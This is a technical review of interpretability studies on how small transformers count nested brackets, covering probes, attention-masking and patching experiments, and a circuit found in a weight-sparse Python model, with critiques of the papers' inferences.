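Version B improved on A by adding a check for strings that start with a closing bracket. The check is redundant, since any such string fails one of the two tests anyway, but the network performs it. Correcting for uneven attention also raised the score, from 77% to 84%. More detailed explanations tended to score lower, and the most detailed version scored lowest.

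The percentages make the explanation look better than it is, because the baseline of shuffled answers has a very high loss. The network is almost always certain, so each wrong answer adds a lot to the loss. About 26% of the random strings were balanced, and a model that always gave a 26% probability of balance would have a loss of 0.57, less than half that of version G. Version G compares better on accuracy, getting 82% right, while always answering "unbalanced" gets 74%. High scores can also mislead. One variant of E took the parts of each position's input from separate strings, and its score rose to 84%. The researchers dismissed the gain because mixing the parts had only obscured other signs of imbalance that the explanation left out. In a later comment on *Causal Scrubbing*, one of them regretted having thought that the numbers were easy to interpret.

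The direct measurements of the first head are more solid. They show that it takes a broad average, with opposite values for openers and closers, as in the 2020 models. The scrubbing results support the claim that the model handles the total test and the running-count test separately, but they show that the later layers use information that the explanation leaves out.

### Reading depth with probes

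In *Emergent Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Tiwari, Gupta and Hahn (2025) used linear probes to read the depth of each bracket type from models trained on Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k. In a follow-up, *Causal Evidence of Stack Representations in Modeling Counter Languages Using Transformers*, Singh (2026) reports their results as *selectivity*, the probe's accuracy minus that of a control probe trained on scrambled labels. Selectivity was 48.8% for Dyck-1, and for one bracket type in each of the other languages it was 68.7% (Shuffle-2), 83.6% (Shuffle-4) and 85.8% (Shuffle-6). Each probe's accuracy must have been at least as high as its selectivity. Even a perfect probe would have a selectivity of 48.8% if its control reached 51.2% accuracy, so the low figure for Dyck-1 doesn't imply a poor probe.

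Tiwari and colleagues describe their finding as a stack representation. But with a separate stack for each bracket type, all the items on a stack are identical, so the stack holds no information beyond its height, and probing for depth can't distinguish it from a counter.

Nor does a successful probe show that the network itself has converted d/t into d. Suppose the hidden vector contains only the average d/t and the inverse position 1/t. A linear probe can give each candidate depth c the score

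2c × (d/t) − c² × (1/t) = (d² − (d − c)²) / t

which is highest when c equals d. At position 10 with a true depth of 2, the scores for depths 1, 2 and 3 are 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. At position 50 they are 0.06, 0.08 and 0.06, so the right answer still wins. Singh's models have learned position encodings, which could provide 1/t. Readable depth is therefore what one would expect if these models average, and it is no evidence of a more elaborate mechanism.

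Tiwari and colleagues did not claim that the models use the depth information. Singh tested whether they do, using models with one layer, four heads and 64 channels. Singh removed the main direction in the probe's weights from the hidden vectors after the last layer. On Shuffle-6, the share of strings with correct predictions at every position fell to almost zero, whereas removing random directions had no effect.

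This is evidence that the output depends on depth, but not much evidence about how the model computes depth. After the ablation, only one linear map remained between the hidden vector and the answer. That map has to separate depth zero from greater depths to decide whether a closer is legal, and a depth probe has to find the same difference, so the two are likely to rely on similar directions however the model counts. Random directions are also a weak control, because removing one of 64 dimensions removes on average only 1/64 of the vector's squared length. Singh proposes intervening in the middle of the network as the next step. Sharma and colleagues found that removing low-dimensional subspaces from the residual stream had comparatively little effect in models with many bracket types.

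### A common method with different tests

In every model whose attention weights researchers have examined, a head averages broadly over the brackets. Where they traced the computation further, a nonlinear test came next. The head averages from the start of the string to the current position under a causal mask, and from the current position to the end in Redwood's classifier. The models also differ in how evenly the head attends and in what the test compares. Dyck-1 and Shuffle-k only require comparing openers with closers, but a depth limit also requires a measure of length, which the start token supplies. The classifier has to combine the results from all positions, which takes another round of attention.

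None of these methods keeps a running counter. An LSTM can add 1 to a stored number at each opener, whereas an averaging head recounts the whole visible string at every position. *Emergent Symbol-like Number Variables in Artificial Neural Networks* (2025) tested this difference in small transformers that had to count objects instead of brackets. In a two-layer model, a running total could pass from one position to the next only through the vectors between the layers. The researchers replaced these vectors with those from sequences with other counts. If the model had carried a total forward, its later predictions should have matched the new count. They concluded that the transformers recompute the count from the context at each step.

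## How do models with several bracket types find the matching opener?

With several bracket types, a model can't choose the next closer from a depth count alone, but it can attend to the last unclosed opener and copy its type. A two-layer transformer can do this by computing depth with an averaging head in the first layer, then using that depth to direct the attention of a head in the second.

### Matching by depth

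The second head has to attend to the latest opener whose depth equals the current depth, which is always the stack top. Every bracket opened after the stack top has already closed, and its depth was greater than the current depth. Earlier openers can share the stack top's depth. In `([]{`, both `[` and `{` have a depth of 2, but only `{` is still open.

Yao and colleagues turn this rule into attention scores. After the first layer, each token's vector has four parts:

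- a code for the bracket type
- a number o, which is 1 for openers and the start token and 0 for closers
- the position divided by the input length n
- the depth code, a point on the unit circle

For 20 bracket types this takes nine numbers, five of them for the type. The score that the head at position i gives to an earlier token j (or to position i itself) is

20D² × (depth code at i · depth code at j) + j/n + 2oⱼ

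where D is the maximum depth. Because codes for different depths have a dot product below 1 − 1/(10D²), a token of the wrong depth loses more than 2 points. A closer loses 2 points because its o is 0. The position term adds at most 1 point, so it can't make up for either loss. It only decides between openers of the right depth, and the latest one wins.

Take the string `([{}])` with D = 3 and n = 6, and put the start token at position 0. After the fourth token, `}`, the depth is 2, and the scores are:

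| Position | Token | Depth | Depth term | Position term | Opener term | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | start | 0 | 149.8 | 0 | 2 | 151.8 |
| 1 | `(` | 1 | 169.5 | 0.17 | 2 | 171.7 |
| 2 | `[` | 2 | 180 | 0.33 | 2 | 182.3 |
| 3 | `{` | 3 | 166.2 | 0.5 | 2 | 168.7 |
| 4 | `}` | 2 | 180 | 0.67 | 0 | 180.7 |

The head selects `[` and copies its vector, including the type code, so the next closer must be `]`. It doesn't select `{` because the `}` that just appeared has already closed it.

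The rest of the string works the same way. At each of the first three positions, the current token is the latest opener at the current depth, so the head attends to it. After `]` the depth is 1 and the head selects `(`. After the final `)` the depth is 0. Only the start token has that depth and an o of 1, so the head selects it, and the string may end. The second MLP converts the copied type into a prediction for the next closer. It also checks the depth code of the current position, because another opener is legal only if the depth is below D.

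This head uses hard attention, which an ordinary softmax can approximate only with very large scores. Two openers at the same depth are at least two positions apart, so the later one's score may be only 2/n higher. In a string of 100 tokens, that difference of 0.02 gives the later opener 2% more weight. To give it 99 times as much weight, the head would have to multiply all its scores by about 230.

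### Attention to the stack top in trained models

Ebrahimi, Gelda and Zhang (2020), in *How Can Self-Attention Networks Recognize Dyck-n Languages?*, observed this attention pattern before Yao and colleagues published their construction. They trained models with two layers and four heads per layer to predict every legal next symbol in strings of 2 to 50 brackets. When a start token preceded the string, each token's second-layer attention went almost entirely to one token, either the last unmatched opener or the start token.

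To measure this, the researchers called a model compatible with a stack on a given string if, after every closer that left some bracket open, at least one head gave its highest weight to the bracket that would be on top of a real stack. Models with a start token, which gives the head something to attend to when the stack is empty, were perfectly compatible at the training lengths. A model without one, trained on two bracket types, was compatible on almost no strings, even at lengths of 40 to 50 brackets, where its accuracy was close to perfect. Strings of this length therefore don't require stack-like attention. Wen and colleagues prove that quite different attention patterns can also solve Dyck languages.

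For the models with a start token, accuracy and compatibility were strongly correlated across string lengths (at least 0.9). But both fell as strings grew longer, so the correlation alone can't show that one depends on the other, and Ebrahimi and colleagues did not intervene on the attention.

Sharma and colleagues tested this dependence directly in models with two layers, one head per layer and learned position encodings. Besides Dyck-(20, 10), they used four harder languages with up to 40 bracket types and depths of up to 18, and trained on 200,000 strings for each. Their main measure was *long-distance accuracy*, the share of correct predictions for closers at least 10 positions after their opener. It was between 98.2% and 100% for the base models and above 99.8% for the harder languages.

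The first-layer head spread its attention broadly. The second-layer head (layer 1 in the paper, which numbers layers from 0) concentrated its attention on a single token, the stack top. In the base models with 64 channels, that token received between 0.98 and 0.997 of the head's attention, compared with about 0.013 under even attention. This pattern was already strong after 5,000 of the 500,000 training steps.

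The researchers then masked the connection to the stack top by setting its score to minus infinity, which gives that token a weight of zero and scales up the other weights so that they still add up to one. In the harder languages, long-distance accuracy fell by 0.967 on average. Masking a random connection lowered it by only 0.014. Subtracting the drop for each language from its original accuracy gives the accuracy that remained:

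| Language | Attention on stack top | Accuracy before | Accuracy after masking | Guessing the type |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dyck-(20, 18) | 0.986 | 0.9999 | 0.046 | 0.050 |
| Dyck-(30, 14) | 0.983 | 0.998 | 0.033 | 0.033 |
| Dyck-(40, 10) | 0.990 | 0.999 | 0.022 | 0.025 |
| Dyck-(40, 18) | 0.983 | 0.999 | 0.027 | 0.025 |

The last column gives the chance of guessing the right type at random, which is 1 in 20, 30 or 40. The models did about as well as chance, so they had no other source for the type of a distant opener. This is stronger evidence than the comparison with removing a random connection, because the stack top receives about 98% of the attention. A randomly chosen connection carries almost none, so removing it could hardly have changed the result.

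### Where the type arrives

Masking shows that the model needs the connection. To find out when the information arrives, researchers use *activation patching*, in which they run a model on an intact and a corrupted input, copy activations from the intact run into the corrupted one, and measure whether the right answer returns. Sharma and colleagues corrupted strings by changing the type of one opener, and kept the cases where the model then predicted the wrong closer. They copied the residual stream at one position and one stage of the network at a time.

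At the position where the model predicts the closer, copying in the intact vector recovered nothing at any stage before the second-layer attention, but recovered the right answer every time at a stage after it. The researchers acknowledge that the full recovery was inevitable, because only steps that process each position separately remain after this last attention block. The lack of recovery at earlier stages is more informative, because it shows that the opener's type isn't present at the current position until the second-layer head copies it there.

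Patching can't show how the head selects its target. Changing `(` to `[` changes a bracket's type but not the depth at any position, so the intact and corrupted runs contain the same depth information. Swapping activations between them can't show whether the model uses that information.

Sharma and colleagues found a similar retrieval step in a small test with English sentences. They trained the same kind of model to choose a singular or plural verb when the sentence contained other nouns besides the subject. In three of four training runs, masking the second-layer connection from the verb position to the subject lowered accuracy from about 99% to about 50%, which is again chance level because there are only two answers. In the fourth run, part of the information passed through the first layer, and they had to mask both layers to get the same drop. The sentence templates contained no nesting,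 so the test supports retrieval through a single connection but does not show whether models use depth.

### Removing depth after the match

A linear probe can predict depth from the last layer's output in the Dyck models. Its predictions had a correlation of 0.67 with depth in the base model and explained 71% to 89% of the variance in the harder languages. When Sharma and colleagues removed the probe's direction from the residual stream, long-distance accuracy in the harder languages did not change.

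They also fitted a probe to the distances between tokens in the nesting tree, in which each bracket pair is a child of the pair around it. This probe reads many directions, and the researchers removed different numbers of them from the base model. The drops in long-distance accuracy were:

| Directions removed | Probe's directions | Random directions |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.000 | 0.197 |
| 4 | 0.006 | 0.301 |
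| 8 | 0.015 | 0.485 |
| 16 | 0.316 | 0.625 |
| 32 | 0.458 | 0.751 |

Sharma and colleagues conclude that depth and distance are decodable but not causally necessary. Their experiment doesn't rule out that the models use depth, because it intervenes too late in the network. The researchers fitted the probes to the output of the last layer and appear to have removed the directions there too, after the second-layer head had already found the opener and copied its type.

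The hand-built network of Yao and colleagues would give the same result. Deleting the depth code from its vectors after the second attention block would leave the type code in place, so the network would still choose the right closer. Deleting the depth code before that block would give every token the same depth term, and the head would select the latest opener even if it was already closed. After `([{}`, for example, it would select `{` instead of `[`. A network that needs depth to match brackets can therefore still pass a test that removes depth after the match.

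Long-distance accuracy also doesn't test whether the model knows when an opener is legal, the one prediction for which the final step needs depth. Dyck-(20, 10) doesn't allow openers at depth 10, and a model that lost its depth information at the output might start to predict them there. But this measure only records whether the model gives the highest score to the right type of closer when a closer is due. The experiment therefore can't rule out that depth matters at the output for other predictions.

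Another result suggests that this kind of removal can miss information a model certainly uses. Sharma and colleagues fitted a probe to the same vectors, and it identified the bracket type at the top of the stack with 100% accuracy. Removing the direction they found with the probe had a much smaller effect than masking the attention connection. They take this to suggest that the models use the stack top in the attention pattern and not in the residual stream. But attention can influence the prediction only by writing to the residual stream, so the bracket type must be there for the final matrix to use it. More likely, the 20 bracket types occupy many directions, and removing a few leaves enough information to tell most types apart. The random removals in the table fit this explanation, since they did more damage as the number of directions grew.

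The distance results support the narrower conclusion that the final choice of closer depends very little on the directions from which distance is easiest to read. Removing up to eight of the probe's directions barely reduced accuracy, while removing eight random ones cut it by nearly half.

### Does depth steer the attention?

Two short strings show what the second-layer head needs to know:

`[(())`

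`[((()`

The first string ends at depth 1 with the `[` at position 1 on top of the stack, so the next closer must be `]`. The second ends at depth 3 with the `(` at position 3 on top, so the next closer must be `)`. Both strings start with `[((`, and under causal masking later tokens can't affect earlier positions, so the head has the same keys for the first three tokens in both. To attend more to position 1 in the first string and position 3 in the second, it must have different queries at position 5.

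The current token is `)` at position 5 in both strings, so the queries can differ only because of what the first layer has gathered from earlier tokens. Depth would be enough to separate the strings, and a broad average over openers and closers provides it. Other information, such as the distance back to the stack top, could also separate them. The example therefore proves that a head needs some information about the earlier nesting to attend reliably to the stack top, but not that this information is depth.

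It also shows why a single layer can't match brackets in this way. In the first layer, the query at position 5 depends only on the token and its position, so it is identical in both strings. One of the extra training runs by Sharma and colleagues is therefore puzzling, because it reached similar long-distance accuracy with specialised attention in the first layer instead of the second. A first-layer head can't pick out the stack top in every string, so this model must have divided the computation differently, but the researchers don't explain how.

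An experiment in the same paper's appendix tests whether depth steers attention by intervening on the queries and keys of the second-layer head. The researchers worked out which directions in the queries and keys corresponded to their probes' directions, removed them, and recomputed the attention. The share of attention on the stack top fell by 0.778 when they removed 8 dimensions, by 0.816 for 16, and by 0.890 for 32. Removing the dimensions from only the queries or only the keys also caused large drops. Keeping only these dimensions was also harmful, so they don't contain all the information the head needs.

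These drops contrast sharply with the near-zero effects at the output, and they suggest that the probes found information that steers the attention. But the appendix doesn't name the probe behind these directions. It was probably the distance probe, because a linear probe that predicts a single number, such as depth, has only one direction. Distance in the nesting tree is closely related to depth but isn't the same, since a token's depth is only its distance from the root. The appendix also doesn't report what happens when the same number of random dimensions is removed from the queries and keys. Removing eight random directions at the output was very damaging, so some of the fall in attention may have nothing to do with nesting.

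Friedman and colleagues found independent evidence in their own two-layer models, which have nearly the same design. They examined the second-layer head's query and key vectors directly and found that direction depended on depth and length depended on position, with longer vectors for later tokens. A dot product is large when two vectors are long and point the same way, so this arrangement favours the latest token at the right depth. The hand-built head also favours this token but keeps position in a separate channel.

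The vectors also showed whether the depth was odd or even. This helps because the tokens after the stack top, up to the current position, always form complete pairs. The stack top is therefore an even number of positions back, so the model can rule out any token at an odd distance.

When Friedman and colleagues reduced the queries and keys to four dimensions, the model still made nearly all the same predictions on strings whose bracket patterns had occurred in training. The researchers had seen depth, position and the odd-even distinction in the first four dimensions, so the head seems to need little beyond these dimensions on familiar patterns. On new patterns the predictions changed considerably, which means the model uses finer information from the full vectors there.

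The head's errors are also consistent with matching by depth. On strings deeper than any in training, when the model made a wrong prediction at one of the shallower depths, the head usually attended to a token whose depth was off by two levels. If the head matches by depth and separates odd from even depths most clearly, the nearest depths it could confuse are two apart. A head that selected its target without using depth would be unlikely to miss by two levels so often.

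None of these experiments changes only the depth in the query and checks whether the attention moves to the opener at the new depth, a test that would be decisive. If the query after `([{}` received the depth code for 1 instead of 2, a head that matches by depth should switch from `[` to `(`, and the model should predict `)` instead of `]`. The existing evidence still favours depth as at least part of what determines where the head attends.

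### When the output needs a count

Removing a depth direction from the final vectors ruined the accuracy of Singh's counting models, but a similar removal did not affect the choice of closer in these matching models. This makes sense because the last step of a counting model needs the counts, while the last step of a matching model can use the bracket type that the head has copied. It can also detect whether any bracket is open without a count, because the head attends to the start token when none is.

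A matching model can therefore choose the right closer without any readable count at the output. In results from Sharma and colleagues, a depth probe fitted to strings of up to 64 tokens had a correlation of only 0.18 with the true depth on strings of at least 128 tokens, yet attention to the stack top remained nearly perfect on those longer strings and long-distance accuracy was at least 99.4%. The depth information that the head relied on may have been intact in the queries and keys, which this probe did not cover.

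Retrieving the bracket type doesn't help in the Python task of choosing between `]` and `]]`, because every bracket is square. Some measure of depth has to reach the output instead.

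## Which circuit counts nested lists in a weight-sparse Python model?

Gao and colleagues traced a three-step circuit for choosing between `]` and `]]`. The embedding of `[` marks every opener, an attention head averages these marks over the context, and a second head compares the average with a threshold. The researchers call this average the nesting depth, but in their description closers contribute nothing to it, so it would measure how common openers are in the text so far.

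### Training with few connections

An ordinary transformer is *dense*, meaning nearly all its weights are nonzero. Each neuron reads from and writes to every channel of the residual stream, and many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A common explanation is *superposition*, the idea that a network represents more concepts than it has channels, so the concepts overlap. Most research on circuits tries to untangle such a network after training. Gao and colleagues instead trained *weight-sparse transformers*, in which nearly all weights are zero. A neuron in such a model can use only a few channels, so spreading one concept over many channels would use up connections needed elsewhere.

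The models follow the design of GPT-2, and most have 8 layers and a context of 256 tokens. After each training step, the researchers kept only the largest weights in every matrix, including the token embeddings, and set the rest to zero. Each model started dense and usually reached its final sparsity halfway through training. In the sparsest models, about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero. The researchers also kept only the largest activations, roughly a quarter of them, at each point in the network.

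Several other design choices affect how a model can count brackets. The model with the bracket circuit is one of those with learned attention sinks. The models use *RMSNorm*, which divides a vector by the root mean square of its coordinates. Unlike layer normalisation, it doesn't subtract the mean first, so a channel at zero stays at zero. Each model also has a *bigram table*, which adds a score to every possible next token based only on the current token, so the sparse weights don't have to encode which tokens often follow each other. The table can't distinguish a flat list from a nested one, because it adds the same scores after any two lists that end in the same token.

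Two OpenAI models, GPT-4-base and GPT-4o-base, generated the 35 billion tokens of Python code used for training, including 10 billion tokens of deliberately simple and repetitive code. The tokeniser has a vocabulary of only 2,048 tokens. OpenAI's *Circuit Sparsity Visualizer and Models*, the guide to the released code, gives the model with the bracket circuit 475 million parameters, including those set to zero.

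Gao and colleagues estimate that a sparse model needs 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as a dense model of similar ability. But when they compared a sparse and a dense model with the same prediction error on Python code, the sparse model's circuits were about a sixteenth of the size, averaged over their tasks.

### Pruning the model to a single task

Bracket counting is one of 20 tasks that the researchers wrote by hand. In each task, the model chooses between two continuations of a piece of Python. The examples come in pairs, with one input for each answer. For every task, the researchers *pruned* the model to find the smallest part that could still do it.

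Pruning masks individual *nodes*. A node is a neuron, a query, key or value channel of a head, or a point where a layer reads from or writes to one residual channel. Each mask either keeps the node's activation or replaces it with its average over the training data. The same masks apply to all tokens and examples, so a circuit can't use one set of nodes for flat lists and another for nested ones.

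The researchers trained the masks by gradient descent. Behind each mask is a number between −1 and 1, and the node stays if the number is positive. A switch that jumps from off to on has no slope for gradient descent to follow, so the method computes gradients as if the switch were a smooth curve. Training then minimises

task loss + c × (number of nodes kept)

where the constant c sets the price of a node. The researchers repeated this with different settings, normally in 256 runs for each model and task, and looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gives to the right answer, so 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86%. Finally, they fitted a scale and a shift to the output scores, because the probabilities from pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is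 justified in general.

The circuit depends on how the model is pruned. *Weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that replacing activations with zeros instead of averages usually gives much smaller circuits at the same loss. Pruning also removes anything the task examples don't require, even if the full model uses it for other code. So a circuit that ignores closing brackets could come from a model that uses them elsewhere.

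The researchers spent about a day on each of three tasks, examining the pruned circuit by hand, removing nodes that made little difference, and using activation patching to check their descriptions of the rest. They are "reasonably confident" in the bracket-counting result, but only for inputs like those in the task.

### From opener to threshold

The parts of the circuit have numbers, and layers count from 0, so layer 2 is the third layer:

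| Step | Part | What it carries |
|---|---|---|
| Detect | Residual channels 759, 826 and 1711 | A mark from the embedding of `[` |
| Detect | Head 125 in layer 2, value channel 12 | The sum of the three marks |
| Average | Residual channel 1249 | The average of that sum over the context |
| Threshold | Head 80 in layer 4, query channel 4 | The average, used as a query |
| Threshold | Residual channel 1079 | A positive value if the list is nested |

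Head 125 has queries close to zero and the same key at every position. Either property would be enough to make all its scores equal, so its attention is uniform. If value channel 12 is a at every `[` and 0 at every other token, then after n tokens with O openers the head writes

x = a × O/n

to channel 1249, up to a constant factor. The embedding of the current token has no influence on where the head attends. Gao and colleagues describe the output as proportional to 1/n, which suggests that this head's learned sink is too weak to matter much.

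Head 80 then turns the graded average into a nearly binary signal, and here the learned sink b is essential. The head uses channel 1249 as its query, so its scores rise with the average. Suppose for simplicity that all n visible tokens have the same key and the same value v. They then share the score s = g × x, where the constant g combines the weights along the way, and the head's output is

v × n exp(s) / (n exp(s) + exp(b)) = v / (1 + exp(b − ln n − s))

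This is an S-shaped curve. The output is close to 0 when s is well below b − ln n, because the sink receives nearly all the attention, and close to v when s is well above that value.

The two lists from the first section show how strong the sink has to be. If each name, comma, equals sign and bracket counts as one token, and `],` also counts as one, then `row = [a, b` has 1 opener in 6 tokens, a share of 0.17, and `grid = [ [a, b], [c, d` has 3 openers in 12 tokens, a share of 0.25. With a = 1, g = 100 and b = 23, the visible tokens receive about 1% of head 80's attention in the flat list and 99% in the nested one. These values for g and b are invented, but any working values must be fairly large. The two averages differ by only 0.08, so the head needs a large g to separate them. A large g also gives flat lists high scores, so the sink must be strong enough to outweigh them. Gao and colleagues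 label the sink as very large in their circuit diagram.

Head 80's attention controls how much it writes, whereas the hand-built networks use an MLP for this. Its positive output in channel 1079 raises the score of `]]`. On a flat list the head writes almost nothing, so `]` must outscore `]]` without it, presumably because of biases and the bigram table.

### How large is the circuit?

The circuit has 7 nodes and 4 edges in the diagram's caption, where an *edge* is a single nonzero weight between two nodes. In the text, it has 6 channels with 283 edges to the rest of the network, plus another 1,217 edges for parts omitted from the description. The edge counts differ because the caption and the text cover different sets of edges.

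The caption counts only the edges that carry the bracket signal. Even so, 4 is fewer than the description implies. Three edges lead from the embedding channels to value channel 12, one from there to channel 1249, one from channel 1249 to head 80's query, and one from head 80's value to channel 1079, which makes six. The figure of 4 comes out if the three embedding channels count as one. The node count then also fits:

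- the merged embedding channel, where layer 2 reads it
- value channel 12 of head 125
- channel 1249, where layer 2 writes to it
- channel 1249 again, where layer 4 reads it
- query channel 4 of head 80
- the value channel of head 80
- channel 1079, where layer 4 writes to it

This is a reconstruction. Gao and colleagues call the diagram simplified and don't list the nodes they counted.

The 283 edges are all the connections between the circuit's channels and the rest of the model, whether or not they matter for closing lists. Here the count of channels is also unclear, because the text names seven (five in the residual stream and two in attention heads) and doesn't specify which six it includes. The researchers give similar totals for two other circuits in their models. One chooses the right closing quotation mark for a string, and the other tracks whether a variable holds a set or a string:

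| Circuit | Parts counted | Edges to the rest of the model |
|---|---|---|
| Closing a string | 2 neurons, 2 attention channels | 41 |
| Tracking a variable's type | 7 attention channels | 100 |
| Counting brackets, as described | 6 channels | 283 |
| Counting brackets, parts left out | 11 attention channels, 48 neurons | 1,217 |

These totals indicate how hard it would be to find a circuit by following connections, without task examples to show which ones matter. The string circuit uses 9 of its 41 edges, and Gao and colleagues are optimistic that a researcher could trace it this way. The bracket diagram shows 4 edges out of 1,500, and they expect that circuit to be difficult to trace without task examples. OpenAI's announcement of the work, *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025), reports that the circuits for more complicated behaviours are harder to explain completely,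 though partial explanations still predict what the model does. *The parameters in weight-sparse transformers are interpretable*, a later paper, addresses the more general problem of understanding single weights on all of the training data instead of on one task.

### What the description leaves out

The 1,217 extra edges come from 11 attention channels in layer 3 and 48 neurons in layer 7, the last layer. Gao and colleagues removed both groups by hand and rescaled two activations to compensate.

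The layer 3 channels also write to channel 1249. One layer 3 head, head 85, does essentially the same thing as head 125 in layer 2, and another copies what layer 2 has already written. The two layers' contributions are highly correlated across the training data and the task examples. The researchers suspected that layer 3 only amplifies the signal from layer 2. If so, replacing layer 3's contribution with a linear function of layer 2's should raise the model's loss only slightly, so they made this replacement and measured the increase in loss on the training data.

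The neurons in layer 7 read channel 1079 and help turn it into a score for `]]`. Removing this last MLP harms the model's performance on the task, but the harm disappears if channel 1079 is larger to begin with. The researchers tried a linear replacement here too. The increases in loss, in nats per token (a nat is the unit of loss when the logarithm is natural), were:

| Part of the model | Set to zero | Linear replacement | Loss avoided |
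|---|---|---|---|
| Layer 3's contribution to channel 1249 | 0.004 | 0.0007 | 83% |
| Outputs of the last MLP | 0.000269 | 0.000058 | 78% |

The last column follows from the other two, so these parts mostly contribute a scaled copy of a signal already in the circuit, and leaving them out doesn't change the basic account. The repetition in layer 3 supports that account, since the model computes the same average twice.

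About a fifth of the effect is still missing in each case. We can't tell from these measurements whether that matters for brackets, because they are averages over all kinds of Python tokens, and only a small fraction of those are the ends of lists. A loss that looks negligible on average could be concentrated there. Gao and colleagues also warn that merging and rescaling nodes can hide superposition, although they think the redundancy in this circuit is probably harmless. They don't give a task loss for the resulting seven-node circuit, so the target of 0.15 applies to the automatically pruned circuit and not necessarily to the one in the diagram.

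### Depth, or the share of openers?

Channel 1249 could at best hold depth divided by length, whatever closing brackets contribute to it. Head 125 divides by the number of tokens, and no part of the circuit supplies a measure of that number to undo the division. RMSNorm can't undo it either, because it rescales the whole residual stream.

Gao and colleagues mention only the embedding of `[` as an input to the average, and they call value channel 12 an "open bracket detector". This implies that no other token contributes. If so, the channel holds the share of tokens that are opening brackets.

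That share can't replace depth in general, but it separates nested lists with short rows from flat lists better than depth divided by length does. The following inputs use the same division into tokens as before, with two tokens in front of each list:

| Unfinished list | Tokens | Openers | Depth | Openers/tokens | Depth/tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flat, 2 items | 6 | 1 | 1 | 0.17 | 0.17 |
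| Flat, 10 items | 22 | 1 | 1 | 0.05 | 0.05 |
| 2 rows of 2 items | 12 | 3 | 2 | 0.25 | 0.17 |
| 10 rows of 2 items | 52 | 11 | 2 | 0.21 | 0.04 |
| 2 rows of 5 items | 24 | 3 | 2 | 0.13 | 0.08 |

Depth divided by length is the same for the short flat list and the list with two short rows, and it is lower for the list with ten short rows than for either flat list, so a threshold on this ratio would fail on these inputs. A threshold of 0.19 on the share of opening brackets classifies the first four lists correctly but fails on the last, whose long rows lower that share. Even this measure therefore works only if the rows are short or the flat lists are long.

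Training on Python is thus one reason for a model to learn the share of openers, and sparsity may be another. The tokeniser merges closing brackets with their neighbours, as in `],` and `]]`, so a model that subtracts closers needs separate embedding weights for each of these tokens, and `]]` would have to count double. A model limited to a few nonzero weights per token might omit those extra weights. This explanation of why training produced the circuit is an untested guess.

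### Three levels in one channel

Gao and colleagues also tested whether the activations in their circuits are effectively binary. They inserted a step function at every node, which limited each activation to two values, and measured how much the task loss rose. The circuits for many tasks still worked. They note that one node in the bracket circuit doesn't seem to fit this scheme but is still understandable, because it has three distinct values: one outside a list, one inside a single list and one inside a list within a list. Judging by its role, this node is most likely channel 1249.

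An average can only approximate three such levels. The share of openers is zero before the first `[`, 1/n inside the first list, and at least 2/n once a second opener appears, where n is the number of tokens averaged. These values form three groups on inputs of similar length, but the nonzero values shrink as n grows. The grouping also works only if no earlier list has closed, because the share of openers stays above zero after a list closes. The lowest level therefore seems to mean "no list yet" and isn't a reliable sign of being outside any list.

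Head 80 reduces the three levels to two because it stays inactive for both a flat list and no list. The circuit as a whole only tests whether the average is high enough for `]]`, and it does not distinguish a depth of 2 from a depth of 3.

### What the released weights could settle

The claim that closers don't contribute to the average is an inference from the paper's wording. Value channel 12 reads three residual channels, and the embeddings of other tokens may also write to them, possibly through some of the 283 edges. If the model's heads are the usual size, head 125 could also have up to 15 other value channels. One of these could handle closers, and pruning would have removed it if the task examples didn't require it. Gao and colleagues' attacks on the model don't settle this, because an unmatched opener or a very long list would also cause errors in a signed average.

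OpenAI has published enough data to check whether the circuit measures the share of openers or depth divided by length. Anyone can download the bracket-counting model's weights from OpenAI's page *Sparse Model from Gao et al. 2025*, and the visualiser files include the masks, activations and samples of the task inputs. The most direct check is to look up the embeddings of `]`, `],` and `]]` in channels 759, 826 and 1711 and combine them with the weights that lead to value channel 12. If the results are near zero, the circuit measures the share of openers. If they are negative and about as large as the result for `[`, with `]]` twice as large, it measures depth divided by length. Intermediate values would mean that the circuit only partly subtracts closers. The task samples would show how long the inputs are and whether other lists come before the one to be closed, which determines how well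 each measure separates the two answers. Neither the paper nor the release notes report these comparisons.

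## Which inputs make the Python circuit miscount?

Channel 1249 holds an average, so it rises as the text gains openers and falls as the text gains anything else. Both can happen without any change in nesting depth. Suppose the circuit predicts `]]` whenever the share of openers is above 0.08. This threshold and the inputs below are invented, and the token counts include any comment before the list:

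| Input | Openers | Tokens | Share of openers | Circuit predicts | Right answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short nested list | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]]` |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]` | `]]` |
| Flat list | 1 | 20 | 0.05 | `]` | `]` |
| Flat list after a comment with a stray opener | 2 | 20 | 0.10 | `]]` | `]` |

Moving the threshold wouldn't help. The short nested list has the same average as the flat list with the stray opener, and the long nested list has the same average as the ordinary flat list.

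Head 80, which applies the threshold, offsets a little of the dilution. Its learned sink competes for attention with all the visible tokens combined, so in a longer text the tokens can outweigh the sink with a lower score each. With the invented settings used earlier for this head (g = 100 and b = 23), the share of openers needed to reach half of the head's full output falls from 0.200 at 20 tokens to 0.193 at 40. Doubling the length therefore lowers the threshold by less than 4%, but it halves the share if the number of openers stays the same.

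### Long nested lists

Gao and colleagues predicted both kinds of error from the circuit before testing for them. In one test, they made nested lists longer and plotted the probability of the correct answer, `]]`, for lists of up to about 70 elements. On long lists, the unpruned model predicted `]` instead. They report that the errors correlate exactly with the activation of channel 1249.

A list of 70 numbers takes about 140 tokens if each number and each comma is one token. That fits in the model's 256-token training context, so these errors don't require inputs longer than the training sequences.

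The activation seems to fall more slowly than the simplest version of the account implies. In Gao and colleagues' plot, the activation scale is labeled from 0.100 to 0.275 in steps of 0.025, which suggests a drop of less than a factor of four. If the input were only a variable name, an equals sign and a list with one inner row, the share of openers would fall by a factor of 11, from 2/13 to 2/143, as the list grew from 5 elements to 70. Other code in front of the list could explain the difference. Sixty tokens of it, with no openers, would reduce the drop to a factor of 2.8. Extra rows would also slow the fall, because each row adds an opener. The paper doesn't specify how much code came before the lists or how they were divided into rows.

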